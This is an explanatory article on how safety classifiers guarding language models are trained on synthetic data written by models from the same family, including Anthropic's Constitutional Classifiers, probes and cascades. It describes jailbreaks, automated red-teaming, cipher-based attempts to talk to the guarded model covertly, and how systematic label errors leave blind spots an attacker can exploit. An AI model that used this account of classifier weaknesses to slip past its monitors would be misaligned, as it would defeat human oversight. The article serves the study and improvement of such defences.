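# Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data from the model family they guard

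## What safety classifiers are and why models write their training data

A safety classifier is a model that scores a language model's input or output text for harm and blocks text that scores too high. Developers already train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. A separate classifier adds a second barrier, which the developer can retrain or adjust without changing the language model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all built such classifiers, and smaller firms publish theirs for anyone to run.

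Training a safety classifier takes a large number of texts labeled harmful or harmless, and language models now write many of them. Often the model that writes the texts belongs to the same family as the model the classifier guards, meaning that one developer made both and they share training data, training methods or a base model. A base model has had its first, general training on text but has not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse. The classifier can therefore learn from examples of harm that reflect the writing model's omissions and habits of phrasing.

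### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the language model answers. Astroware AI released one in July 2026, and its report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), acknowledges that a prompt that looks fine can still lead to a harmful answer. A safe prompt can also become unsafe once the model combines it with a retrieved document or several earlier turns of conversation.

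An output classifier scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built for its language model, Claude. It scores the answer again at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the system can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic ran it together with an input classifier.

Neither classifier in that pair scores the question and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get answers that were recognizably harmful only when read with the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer a batch of tokens at a time, using the conversation as context. Running it took about 50% more compute because a larger model now processed the output.

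To reduce computation, they arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small first stage scores all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that the first stage can raise many false alarms and still be tolerable for users, because a flag there leads to a second look instead of a refusal.

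In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier whose input is the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes while it produces text. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the scores from both stages with nearly equal weights.

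### Threshold, miss rate and false-positive rate

A classifier's output is a number, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. In Google's classifier, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *ShieldGemma*, the developer gives the model a text and a rule and asks whether the text violates the rule. The score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers. At the settings the team used for its tests, it is

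$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 yields a score of 0.75.

The developer chooses a threshold, the score above which the system blocks an item. This choice affects both the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it blocks.

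Suppose a system handles 100,000 exchanges in a day, 100 of them harmful. With a low threshold, the classifier blocks 95 of the harmful exchanges and 999 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is only 1%, but about nine in ten of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. If the developer raises the threshold so that the classifier blocks 80 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones, the false-positive rate drops to about 0.05%, but the miss rate rises to 20%. No threshold removes both errors. Lowering both together requires a better classifier, which takes better training data or a stronger model.

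Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype classifier for robustness, and it refused roughly 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version built to the same rules refused about 1.74%, after changes that included more harmless training examples and new thresholds.

Block rates from live traffic usually include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's own summary describes this as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but some of the flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system blocked wrongly.

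### Why developers turned to generated data

Large developers have plenty of real conversations to train on, but *ShieldGemma* lists several problems with using them. They contain too few harmful examples, with too little variety and too few hostile prompts among them, and using them raises privacy concerns for the people who wrote them. At the 0.05% flag rate, the system would flag about fifty of 100,000 real exchanges, and a developer interested in the same dangers would still have to sort the harmful from the harmless. Sharma and colleagues used no production data for the pool of harmless texts they added to their training data, and collected the material from outside contractors.

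Labels also cost money. Google's team had gathered about 134,000 texts, nearly all of them written by a model, and wanted three people to rate each text it used. Rating them all would have taken about 400,000 judgements, so the team sent raters only 15,000 texts, mostly those on which an earlier Google model was least certain. It kept 10,500 of these for training.

Synthetic data also makes it easier to change a classifier's policy. Labelled conversations reflect the policy of whoever labelled them, so a new policy means labelling again. Sharma and colleagues instead wrote their policy as a constitution, a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, and had a model generate examples from it. The list permits help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but forbids help with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. When they noticed a weakness, they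 could change the list and generate new data without collecting anything by hand. They first built classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then wrote a separate constitution for chemical weapons alone and trained new classifiers on data generated from it.

Generated data entered the field gradually. Older moderation tools, such as Google's Perspective service of 2017, dealt with comments that people wrote on websites, which differ a good deal from prompts to a language model and the model's answers. In 2022 Markov and colleagues at OpenAI published work on a moderation service that, as Sharma and colleagues summarise it, stressed data quality and active learning (picking the most informative examples for people to label) and used some synthetic text. Meta's Llama Guard of 2023 set the pattern of fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrow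 task) to sort prompts and answers by type of risk, using data that its developers had collected and annotated. ShieldGemma, released in 2024, was trained mainly on text that a model generated, but people still labelled it.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025, also took the labels from the generation process. If the developer asks the generator for a harmful answer, the answer enters the training set labeled as harmful, a practice known as label by construction. People write the rules instead of rating examples, which allows much larger training sets. HaloGuard's corpus, built from a constitution of 2,940 subcategories, has 1,259,451 records in 46 languages, more than a hundred times the size of ShieldGemma's training set.

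Developers don't have to use their own models to write training data, but there are practical reasons to. Ordinary commercial models tend to refuse requests for harmful text. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply but not to refuse, and a developer can most easily get such a model by making it. ServiceNow, a business-software company, reports in *AprielGuard* (2025) that part of its harmful training text came from uncensored models it had developed in-house. The company also complains that several rival classifiers were trained on text from closed commercial models such as GPT-4, whose licences restrict what others may do with the classifiers.

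### Five roles for a model

"Trained on data from the same family" can mean several things, because developers can use a language model at five points in building a classifier.

The **generator** writes the training examples. The **labeller**, which may be a person or another model, decides which of them count as harmful. There may also be no labeller, if the way an example is made determines its label. The **starting point** is the language model that the developer fine-tunes into the classifier, which keeps that model's general knowledge. The **guarded model** is the one whose traffic the classifier screens. The **grader** scores the tests. In Anthropic's tests, this is a rubric grader, a language model that compares an answer with a checklist of harmful details. The checklist also comes from the model family. A helpful-only model first answers the forbidden questions, and a model then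 draws up the list from those answers.

Any two of these models may come from the same family, and the effect depends on which two. If the generator and the guarded model are related, the training examples may resemble the text the classifier will see in use, which is an advantage. If the model the classifier was built from is related to the guarded model, both may fail to recognise the same harmful request. A grader from the same family could overlook the same things as the classifier during testing.

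The table sets out who or what fills each role in six published systems.

| Classifier | Generator | Labeller | Starting point | Guarded model | Grader of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | A helpful-only model, name not disclosed | None: label by construction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rubric grader, model not disclosed |
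| Constitutional Classifiers, later version (Sharma and colleagues) | A helpful-only model, name not disclosed | None: label by construction | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Rubric grader, model not disclosed |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Not disclosed | Label by construction; in the probe experiments, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, plus a probe on the guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rubric grader, model not disclosed |
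| *ShieldGemma* | Gemini | Three human raters, by majority | Gemma 2 | No particular model | Human labels |
| *AprielGuard* | Mixtral-8x7B and in-house uncensored models | Label by construction; a model, name not disclosed, weeds out failures | A smaller variant of the base model behind Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker | No particular model | Labels of public benchmarks and of an in-house test set |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | English text: not disclosed; translations: Qwen, GPT-OSS and Grok models | Label by construction; a model, name not disclosed, checks and rewrites | Qwen3.5 | No particular model | Labels of public benchmarks |

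Only Anthropic's rows list a guarded model. The other three developers release their classifiers for use with whatever language model a customer runs, so the customer's choice determines whether the classifier and the guarded model belong to the same family. Among Anthropic's systems, the overlap is closest in the prototype, which was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also guarded it. The probe is tied more closely to the guarded model in one respect, because it does not process text itself and relies entirely on what the guarded model computes.

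Anthropic has not named the model that generated its classifier's training data. It was probably a Claude model, since Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether reworded test prompts had kept their meaning. They say they left out some details to protect the system's security, which is a fair reason, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the generator is related to the classifier or to the model it guards.

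ShieldGemma is less closely tied to the model that generated its data. Google made both that model, Gemini, and Gemma 2, which ShieldGemma is built on, but the team had human raters assign the labels because Gemini might produce harmless text when asked for harmful text. HaloGuard is built on a Qwen model, and models from three developers translated its training data. Other Qwen models handled the Chinese, Indian and African languages, among others.

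Other developers also commonly build classifiers from their own models. According to *AprielGuard*, Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned gpt-oss, and one version of IBM's Granite Guardian is a fine-tuned Granite model. For OpenAI's deployed safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues cite company documents from 2025 that describe a fast classifier for the topic, such as whether a text concerns biology, followed by a check that takes more compute. This description doesn't cover who wrote the training examples.

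Developers usually name the model a classifier was built from, since that tells customers what they are running. They say least about the generator, the model whose examples teach the classifier what counts as harmful. What does the classifier inherit when the generator comes from the same family as the model being guarded?

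## How a written list of rules becomes a trained classifier

A classifier can inherit traits from the generator only through its training data, but the model that the developer fine-tunes into the classifier also has tendencies of its own. Sharma and colleagues describe the training data and the fine-tuned model in enough detail to follow the process from the list of rules to the finished classifier. This section illustrates the process with an invented example, in which someone asks a chatbot about home-made soap. The question is harmless, but it shares some vocabulary with harmful questions because soap-making uses lye, a caustic chemical that burns skin.

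### The list of rules

Sharma and colleagues print one constitution in full, the one for chemical weapons. Its harmful side covers any conversation about obtaining, producing, formulating or delivering a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's strictest list. It also covers ways to get around the controls on those chemicals and on the less restricted ones in Schedule 2.

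The harmless side is much longer and falls into three groups. One is ordinary chemistry, which includes an entry for soap and detergent production, where the invented question belongs. Another contains harmful topics such as phishing scams, counterfeit money and home-made bombs, which the team put there because this classifier must recognise only chemical weapons. The third contains everyday requests, like a workout plan or a film review.

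Some odd-looking everyday entries share phrases with the harmful list. They include developing release systems for a computer program and scaling up production in agriculture, while the harmful list has release systems for a weapon and scaled-up production of a chemical agent. Presumably the team wanted to train the classifier on these phrases in both harmless and harmful contexts.

At this step people decide what counts as harm and define a set of labeled categories. Anthropic later used a finer division when it released Claude Opus 4 with this kind of classifier. Its report on the stricter safeguards for that release, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), sets out three classes: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that may be legitimate but relate to the dangers in question. Anthropic generated prompts and answers for each class, at first only for biological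 weapons. The report doesn't specify how much of the third class the classifier should block.

### Questions and answers

A helpful-only model writes queries for the categories. For the soap entry, it might write "Why does my grandmother's soap recipe need such an exact amount of lye?", with the label harmless. The constitution contains only a short phrase about soap, so the model supplies the grandmother, the lye and the tone of the question. It does the same for the harmful categories.

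The helpful-only model then writes answers to each query. A harmless answer to the soap question would explain that lye turns fat into soap, that too little lye leaves the bar greasy, and that too much leaves lye in the bar, which irritates the skin. Each answer's label comes from the instruction the model received.

According to Sharma and colleagues, the model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query, but they don't explain what a harmful answer to a harmless question would look like. If the model were asked for a harmful answer about soap and wrote another sensible explanation of lye, that text would be labeled harmful in the data, although nothing in it breaks a rule.

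### Removing refusals

Even a helpful-only model sometimes declines to answer. If these refusals stayed in the data as examples of harmful answers, the classifier would learn to associate polite refusals with harm. The team therefore uses another language model to identify refusals among the generated queries and answers, then removes them. The team also advises other developers to remove off-topic answers.

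At this step, the model only has to recognise refusals. Sharma and colleagues describe no check here on whether the remaining texts are labelled correctly. The mislabelled soap answer gets through along with the good one, because it stays on the subject and refuses nothing.

### Transformations

The team then changes the form of each surviving text in ways that are supposed to preserve its meaning. It translates texts, has a language model paraphrase them, varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), rewrites texts in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. For example, the soap question could appear in Portuguese, in a chatty paraphrase, after a system prompt for a chemistry tutoring service, or with all three changes at once.

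Ten transformations, applied singly or in ordered pairs of different ones, turn a single text into 100 variants. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Each variant takes its label from the original, though, so a mislabelled soap answer would produce 100 more mislabelled examples. The variants also depend on which changes of wording the paraphrasing model treats as preserving the meaning.

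A change of form changes the label in one case, when someone is trying to set up coded communication with the guarded model. The team trains the input classifier to block these attempts, whatever the message. If someone asked the soap question while trying to teach the model a new cipher, the right label would be "harmful".

### Automated red teaming

For some versions of the classifier, the team also had a helpful-only model write attacks. They gave it descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and forbidden queries from the earlier steps. The model first outlined a whole conversation and then filled in each stage, which produced longer and more varied attacks than a single request would have. The soap question wasn't used in this step because it isn't forbidden.

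Helpful-only models then judge whether the system under attack refused and whether its reply was harmful under the written definitions. Many attacks that passed this check had drifted from the original question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore compares the reply with the answer a helpful-only model gave to the plain question, and the team drops attacks where the two have too little in common.

All of these examples are harmful, so a language model also writes a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and the harmless conversations together generally make up less than 2% of the training samples. The team left both out of the chemical-weapons system because the harmless conversations were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels less reliable.

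When someone finds a new jailbreak against a deployed system, Anthropic can also have a language model write many examples like it and retrain the classifier on them. The company aims to do this within days or weeks, depending on how severe the jailbreak is.

### Text from people

The last ingredient is the contractors' pool of harmless text, which Anthropic's blog post announcing the method (February 2025) describes as a fixed set of queries. People have the most influence on the examples themselves at this step, and their questions show the classifier something of how people write. The soap question is now among these examples and is also labeled harmless.

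This pool is labelled harmless on the assumption that the contractor's material contains nothing harmful. For the prototype, the team used datasets collected for preference modelling, in which people compare alternative answers to the same prompt. The answers in such datasets usually come from language models, so some of the text in the harmless pool may also be Claude's, though Sharma and colleagues don't say so.

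### Fine-tuning

The team then fine-tunes a language model on the large set of labelled texts. The input and output classifiers learn in different ways.

For the input classifier, the team puts each prompt in a template that describes the task and ends partway through a sentence about whether the dialog was harmful. The model learns to complete the sentence, and for the soap question the right ending is that the dialog was not harmful. The template also includes instructions, such as to flag completely unintelligible text and to leave alone an innocent conversation about a cake recipe. The input classifier therefore gets the policy from both the examples and the template.

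Sharma and colleagues get the output classifier's token-by-token scores from a value head, a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. In their tests the sentence-completion method was more accurate for both inputs and outputs, though its advantage was smaller for outputs. They chose the value head anyway because it made streaming simpler.

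### The training objective

Training adjusts the classifier to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss of the output classifier is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{n=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y, p_n)$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole text, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $p_n$ is the classifier's estimated probability, after reading $n$ tokens, that the whole text is harmful.

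The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss used in language models' general training. It keeps the classifier close to what it already knows about language while it learns a narrow task, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The term doesn't depend on the label, so wrong labels don't affect it and it can't correct them.

The other term is the cross-entropy between the label and the estimate,

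$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y, p_n) = -\,y \ln p_n - (1-y)\ln(1-p_n)$$

which is small when the estimate agrees with the label and grows without limit as the classifier becomes confident of the opposite. The team adds it up over every token, always against the label of the whole text, because the data contains no mark showing where in an answer the harm begins.

Suppose the soap answer is 400 tokens long and the classifier gives it a score of 0.02 at every token. With the correct label, the penalty is about 0.02 per token, or 8 in total. With the wrong label, it is about 3.9 per token, or roughly 1,565 in total. One wrong label therefore pushes the classifier in the wrong direction at all 400 tokens, and the push is strongest when the classifier was confidently correct. Because the loss is summed over tokens, a long mislabelled answer also does more damage than a short one.

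The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. The score that minimises cross-entropy is the share of similar training texts labelled harmful. If 3 in 100 harmless answers about soap are mislabelled at random, the best score for such an answer rises from 0 to 0.03, which is too low to cross a sensible threshold. If the generator instead makes the mistake every time, so that each soap question comes with one harmless answer labelled correctly and another labelled harmful, the best score is 0.5. More data from the same generator would not lower it, because the new texts would contain the same mistake.

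The whole-text label causes trouble even when it is correct. Many harmful answers open harmlessly, and the loss still pushes the classifier towards 1 on the opening. Sharma and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by changing how they calculate $p_n$ as training goes on. If $s_n$ is the value head's score at token $n$, then

$$p_n = (1-\omega)\,s_n + \omega \max_{m \le n} s_m$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 at three-quarters of the way through training. At first each token's own score counts. Later the highest score so far counts, as it does in use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Going straight to the highest score made training unstable, because only the top-scoring token then receives a correction.

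The shift also changes which tokens a label error affects. Suppose that late in training, when $\omega = 1$, the soap answer reaches its highest score, 0.30, at the word "lye" on token 40. The prediction is then 0.30 at all 361 positions from that token to the end. If the answer is correctly labeled harmless, training at all these positions lowers the score at "lye", which helps the classifier recognize that the word is normal in soap making, but if the answer is mislabeled harmful, training raises that score, and the classifier learns to treat the most suspicious-looking word in a harmless text as evidence of harm.

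Sharma and colleagues tested whether the scores rose early enough to stop harmful answers. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When only the output classifier had caught an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier would have blocked it. A language model compared these fragments with an unrestricted answer and classified 117 of them as harmful, about 1.2% of the attempts.

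### Who guarded whom, and what the paper leaves out

The 2025 work contains three systems. The prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An improved version with the same broad coverage still guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The chemical-weapons system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the October 2024 release. Its classifiers were built from the pretrained-only version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had worked better than the versions with further training.

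Sharma and colleagues don't name the generator or publish the instructions it received, though they print many other prompts, including those for grading. Anthropic wrote in its blog post that it generated the prompts and answers "with the help of Claude". Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who trained on an early version of the same dataset, are more specific in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). That version had about 70,000 prompts on biological weapons, half of them harmful and half harmless, and they write that models in the Claude 3.5 series generated all of them.

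A Claude 3.5 model generated the data for the early version. If the prototype used the same generator, Claude 3.5 models wrote the training examples, became the classifier and produced the answers it screened. It is not known which Claude 3.5 model wrote the data, or whether a newer model replaced it for later versions.

### What changed in 2026

For the 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues made data with the 2025 method, using a constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They changed what they trained on that data.

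The exchange classifier, which replaced the separate input and output classifiers, needed no special training. The team took its input classifier, which it had trained on generated prompts, and ran it on the conversation as the model wrote its answer. The team then added the cascade and finally the probe.

| System | Starting point of the classifiers | Guarded model | Compute (older pair = 100) |
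|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 for inputs; a smaller internal model for outputs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | An internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 |
| Final system | A probe on the guarded model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 |

Part of the reduction in compute came from newer models and better engineering. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of three. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

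Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already tested the idea of a first-stage probe in a 2025 study. They used the same 70,000 generated prompts to train three kinds of classifier: probes, separate classifiers of several sizes, and classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a larger model. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. None of the classifiers had yet faced attackers trying to beat that specific classifier.

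For the 2026 probe, the team changed the training objective. The probe computes a raw score at each token from the guarded model's activations, and the team averages these scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't condemn a text. Its loss is again a cross-entropy between these scores and the label of the whole exchange, but each position $t$ now has a weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}}$$

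where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score, positive when the probe leans towards harmful and negative when it leans towards harmless. A position with a score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. Two conversations may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. The unweighted cross-entropy would push the probe towards 0.5 on that opening, whereas the weighted version lets it score the opening as harmless at almost no cost and respond when the harm begins.

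The weights for one text always add up to 1, so a long mislabelled answer no longer counts for more than a short one. But training still makes the largest corrections where the score is highest. If the soap answer were labelled harmful, training would mostly raise the score of its most suspicious passage, probably the one about burns.

In the experiments that developed the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the labels from the generation process with soft labels, which are scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. These came from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 on the same kind of synthetic data. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, so its labels and inputs both derived from the same model.

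Soft labels could in principle repair scattered mistakes. A classifier that has seen hundreds of correctly labelled soap answers would probably give an occasional mislabelled one a low score. But it would learn any mistake that the generator makes consistently and pass it on. The team found that the probe performed similarly with plain labels.

### Counting the decisions

The table lists the points at which a language model's judgement shapes the training data in these systems.

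| What the model decides | Which model | Where the step occurs |
|---|---|---|
| What a request in each category sounds like | A helpful-only model; the Claude 3.5 series in an early version | All versions |
| What a harmful or harmless answer contains | A helpful-only model, apparently a Claude model | All versions |
| Which texts are refusals | Not named | All versions |
| Which rewordings keep the meaning | Not named | All versions |
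| What an attack looks like | A helpful-only model | Prototype and its improved version |
| Whether an attack drew out a harmful reply | Helpful-only models | Prototype and its improved version |
| Whether the reply answers the original question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prototype and its improved version |
| What a harmless question about a dangerous subject sounds like | Not named | Prototype and its improved version |
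| How harmful an exchange is, as a soft label | A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | 2026 probe experiments |

The chemical-weapons system has four such points, the prototype has eight, and the probe experiments have at least five. In every system the classifier also starts from a Claude model or reads the activations of one, so the model family influences the classifier directly as well as through the data. Anthropic has explicitly named the model at only a few of these points, so some of the nine could involve another developer's model, although nothing suggests that they do.

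Some of these points matter much more than others. A filter that misses a few refusals adds a little noise, while the model that writes the answers determines what nearly all the harmful examples look like. People write the rules, choose the transformations, supply the harmless pool and change the rules when the finished classifier performs badly. Sharma and colleagues don't describe anyone reading the generated examples and checking the labels, as Google's raters did for *ShieldGemma*.

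## Whose idea of harm the labels carry

If nobody checks the labels on generated examples, the classifier learns whatever idea of harm is reflected in the generator's output. A developer can write a careful policy and still train a classifier that enforces a slightly different one, because a model first turns the policy into training examples.

### Label by construction

Under label by construction, the developer settles the label before the text exists. If $c$ is a category in the constitution, $\mathrm{side}(c)$ the side it sits on, harmful or harmless, $G$ the generator, $x$ the text and $y$ the label, then

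$$x \sim G(\cdot \mid c), \qquad y = \mathrm{side}(c)$$

The label depends on the category alone. A person or a model acting as labeller would read $x$ and choose $y$ from its content.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a paper from a team at Apple that trained small classifiers on generated examples, argues that developers should clean such data and treat all its labels as weak, meaning useful on average but individually unreliable.

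### Intention, rules and reading

People write a constitution to prevent some harm they have in mind. For Anthropic's chemical-weapons system, that harm was help that would let someone without expert training carry out the complex steps towards a weapon. The written rules can cover more or less than their writers intended. The generator then writes text for each rule, so the line between harmful and harmless in the training examples is, in effect, only the generator's interpretation of the rules.

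The constitution that Sharma and colleagues print leaves many cases unclear. It forbids any conversation about producing a Schedule 1 chemical, but it permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". A pupil who asks how armies came to use poison gas in the First World War should get an answer that touches on production. Taken literally, the rules both forbid and allow this answer. Sharma and colleagues would presumably allow it, but the constitution doesn't specify how much detail would make it harmful. It also lists data on how to access chemical laboratories as harmful and access to a college laboratory as harmless. In both cases, the generator's output determines where the boundary between harmful and harmless falls.

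*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for AI models with laws and finds ambiguity in both how the rules are written and how they are applied to a case. Under a rule like "minimize harm", a model might count only physical injury in one case and include emotional or reputational damage in the next.

Different models also apply the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025), three leading models were given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and judged whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. Agreement would probably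 be higher on everyday cases, because the study deliberately used scenarios that set values against each other.

Even a single model can interpret the same rule differently depending on how it is presented. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on a rule shown alone and shown among the full set. Almost all the large changes were towards leniency when the model saw the full set. Many involved style rules, such as "Be warm", but one involved a rule about preventing imminent real-world harm. A generator that receives one category at a time may therefore apply a different standard of harm from one that receives the whole constitution. Anthropic hasn't published which of these its generator receives.

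### Two kinds of wrong label

The mislabelled soap answer described earlier is a watered-down example, meaning that the generator was asked for harmful text but wrote something tame. Other watered-down examples might be a vague outline or an ordinary explanation in a sinister tone. A classifier trained on them learns to block harmless text that resembles them, which raises its false-positive rate.

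The opposite error happens when the generator is asked for harmless text on a sensitive subject but includes details that the policy forbids. The classifier learns to let those details through, and the miss rate rises.

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026), of the company Plurai, measured how much unchecked labels can matter. They trained small classifiers to enforce narrow rules, such as a ban on revealing employees' locations. To produce the training data, they gave GPT-5-mini a target label and had it write a borderline case to fit. Another copy of the model then argued for the label, and two more copies acted as judges. Unless both judges accepted the label within two rounds of debate, the generator rewrote the text. After too many failures, the system discarded it.

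One rule concerned users who repeatedly send a chatbot the same message. The generator had to write a conversation that didn't trigger the rule, and it wrote one in which a betting service's customer asked three questions about how the number of bets in a combined wager affects the payout. One judge objected that all three were the same question in different words, so the generator replaced one with a question about cashing out early. Without the debate, the original conversation would have entered the training set as an example that didn't trigger the rule.

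On test examples compiled by people, a classifier trained on the checked data was right 85% of the time, and one trained on unchecked data 58%. Guessing would score about 50%. When a single model criticised and revised its own texts, accuracy was 53%, which Mazza and Levi attribute to a model's tendency to reinforce its first judgement. Anthropic's unchecked labels are probably much better than theirs, because Mazza and Levi deliberately asked for borderline cases.

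Debate can catch a text that doesn't fit its label, but the generator, advocate and judges were all GPT-5-mini. If the model applies a rule more loosely than the rule's author would, every copy is likely to accept the same wrong label.

Anthropic left the automated red-teaming data, which had noisy "benign" examples, out of the chemical-weapons system, and so avoided some borderline cases. Sharma and colleagues cite preliminary experiments for this choice but give no figures. Dropping the data removes wrong labels, but it also removes the borderline examples the classifier most needs. Its scores on borderline cases then depend on how it generalises from clearer ones and on what its starting model already associates with harm.

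### A worked example

Suppose a company's policy forbids its chatbot to help with deceptive advertising. Fake customer reviews make up a tenth of what the policy forbids, but the generator treats them as ordinary marketing copy. When the developer asks for harmful text, it writes false health claims and bogus discounts but never a fake review. It occasionally includes fake reviews among the slogans and newsletters it writes as harmless text.

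Suppose the training set has 10,000 texts labelled harmful and 10,000 labelled harmless in this category, and all 300 fake reviews in it are labelled harmless. Training then pushes the score for fake reviews towards 0, and a classifier that learns the data perfectly lets all of them through.

The developer then has the same generator write a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, including 30 fake reviews labelled harmless. The classifier passes all 30, which is correct according to the labels, and the test reports a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 0%. In real use, about 100 of every 1,000 texts that break the policy in this category are fake reviews. The classifier passes all of them, so its true miss rate in the category is about 10%.

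Correcting the test labels by hand would reveal only part of the problem, because the generator seldom writes fake reviews, which makes them rarer in the test than in real use. The corrected test set would contain 1,030 harmful texts, of which the classifier misses 30, so the measured miss rate would rise to 2.9%. Thirty wrong labels in 2,000 can lower the measured overall error rate on those texts by at most 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the fake reviews score about as low as honest ones, and a threshold that catches them would block honest reviews too.

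If the policy had ten equally common categories and the generator misread only this one, the overall miss rate would be 1%, which many developers would accept. But someone who wanted fake reviews could get one every time. For a dangerous subject, the average miss rate matters less than whether the classifier consistently misses some part of it.

Classifiers score better on text that a model wrote, although the reason isn't always clear. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard on hate speech written by a model. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92. On a collection of ten datasets that people had labelled, the two scored 0.77 and 0.74.

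But the human labels are also flawed. The team merged datasets with different definitions and counted as unsafe any text the original labellers had called offensive. One of these texts is a person admitting that they ate yellow snow as a child. Part of the drop therefore comes from labels that few policy authors would want to enforce.

### Notions of harm in the starting model

A classifier can also inherit an idea of harm through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, independently of the data. Sharma and colleagues used the same data and settings to train classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, a version also trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a helpful-only version. The base model gave the best input and output classifiers.

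Further training may leave a model with notions of harm that conflict with the constitution. For example, it may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

This result is about what a classifier inherits from its starting weights. All three classifiers trained on the same generated texts, so the experiment can't show whether the generator's idea of harm affects the classifiers through the data. To test that, a developer would keep the starting model fixed, change the generator, and score the resulting classifiers against human labels.

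Sharma and colleagues say only that their explanation is likely, and the helpful-only version's result doesn't fit it well. Training a model to comply with everything should weaken any habit of treating whole subjects as forbidden, yet this version also did worse than the pretrained one. Perhaps any specialised training makes a model harder to retrain for a new task, in which case the result has little to do with harm.

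If their explanation is right, a generator's own notions of harm may also shape the synthetic data it writes. The fine-tuned model's old notions survived training on a large set of examples that contradicted them, and a generator is only given the rules in a prompt.

### How far models and people agree

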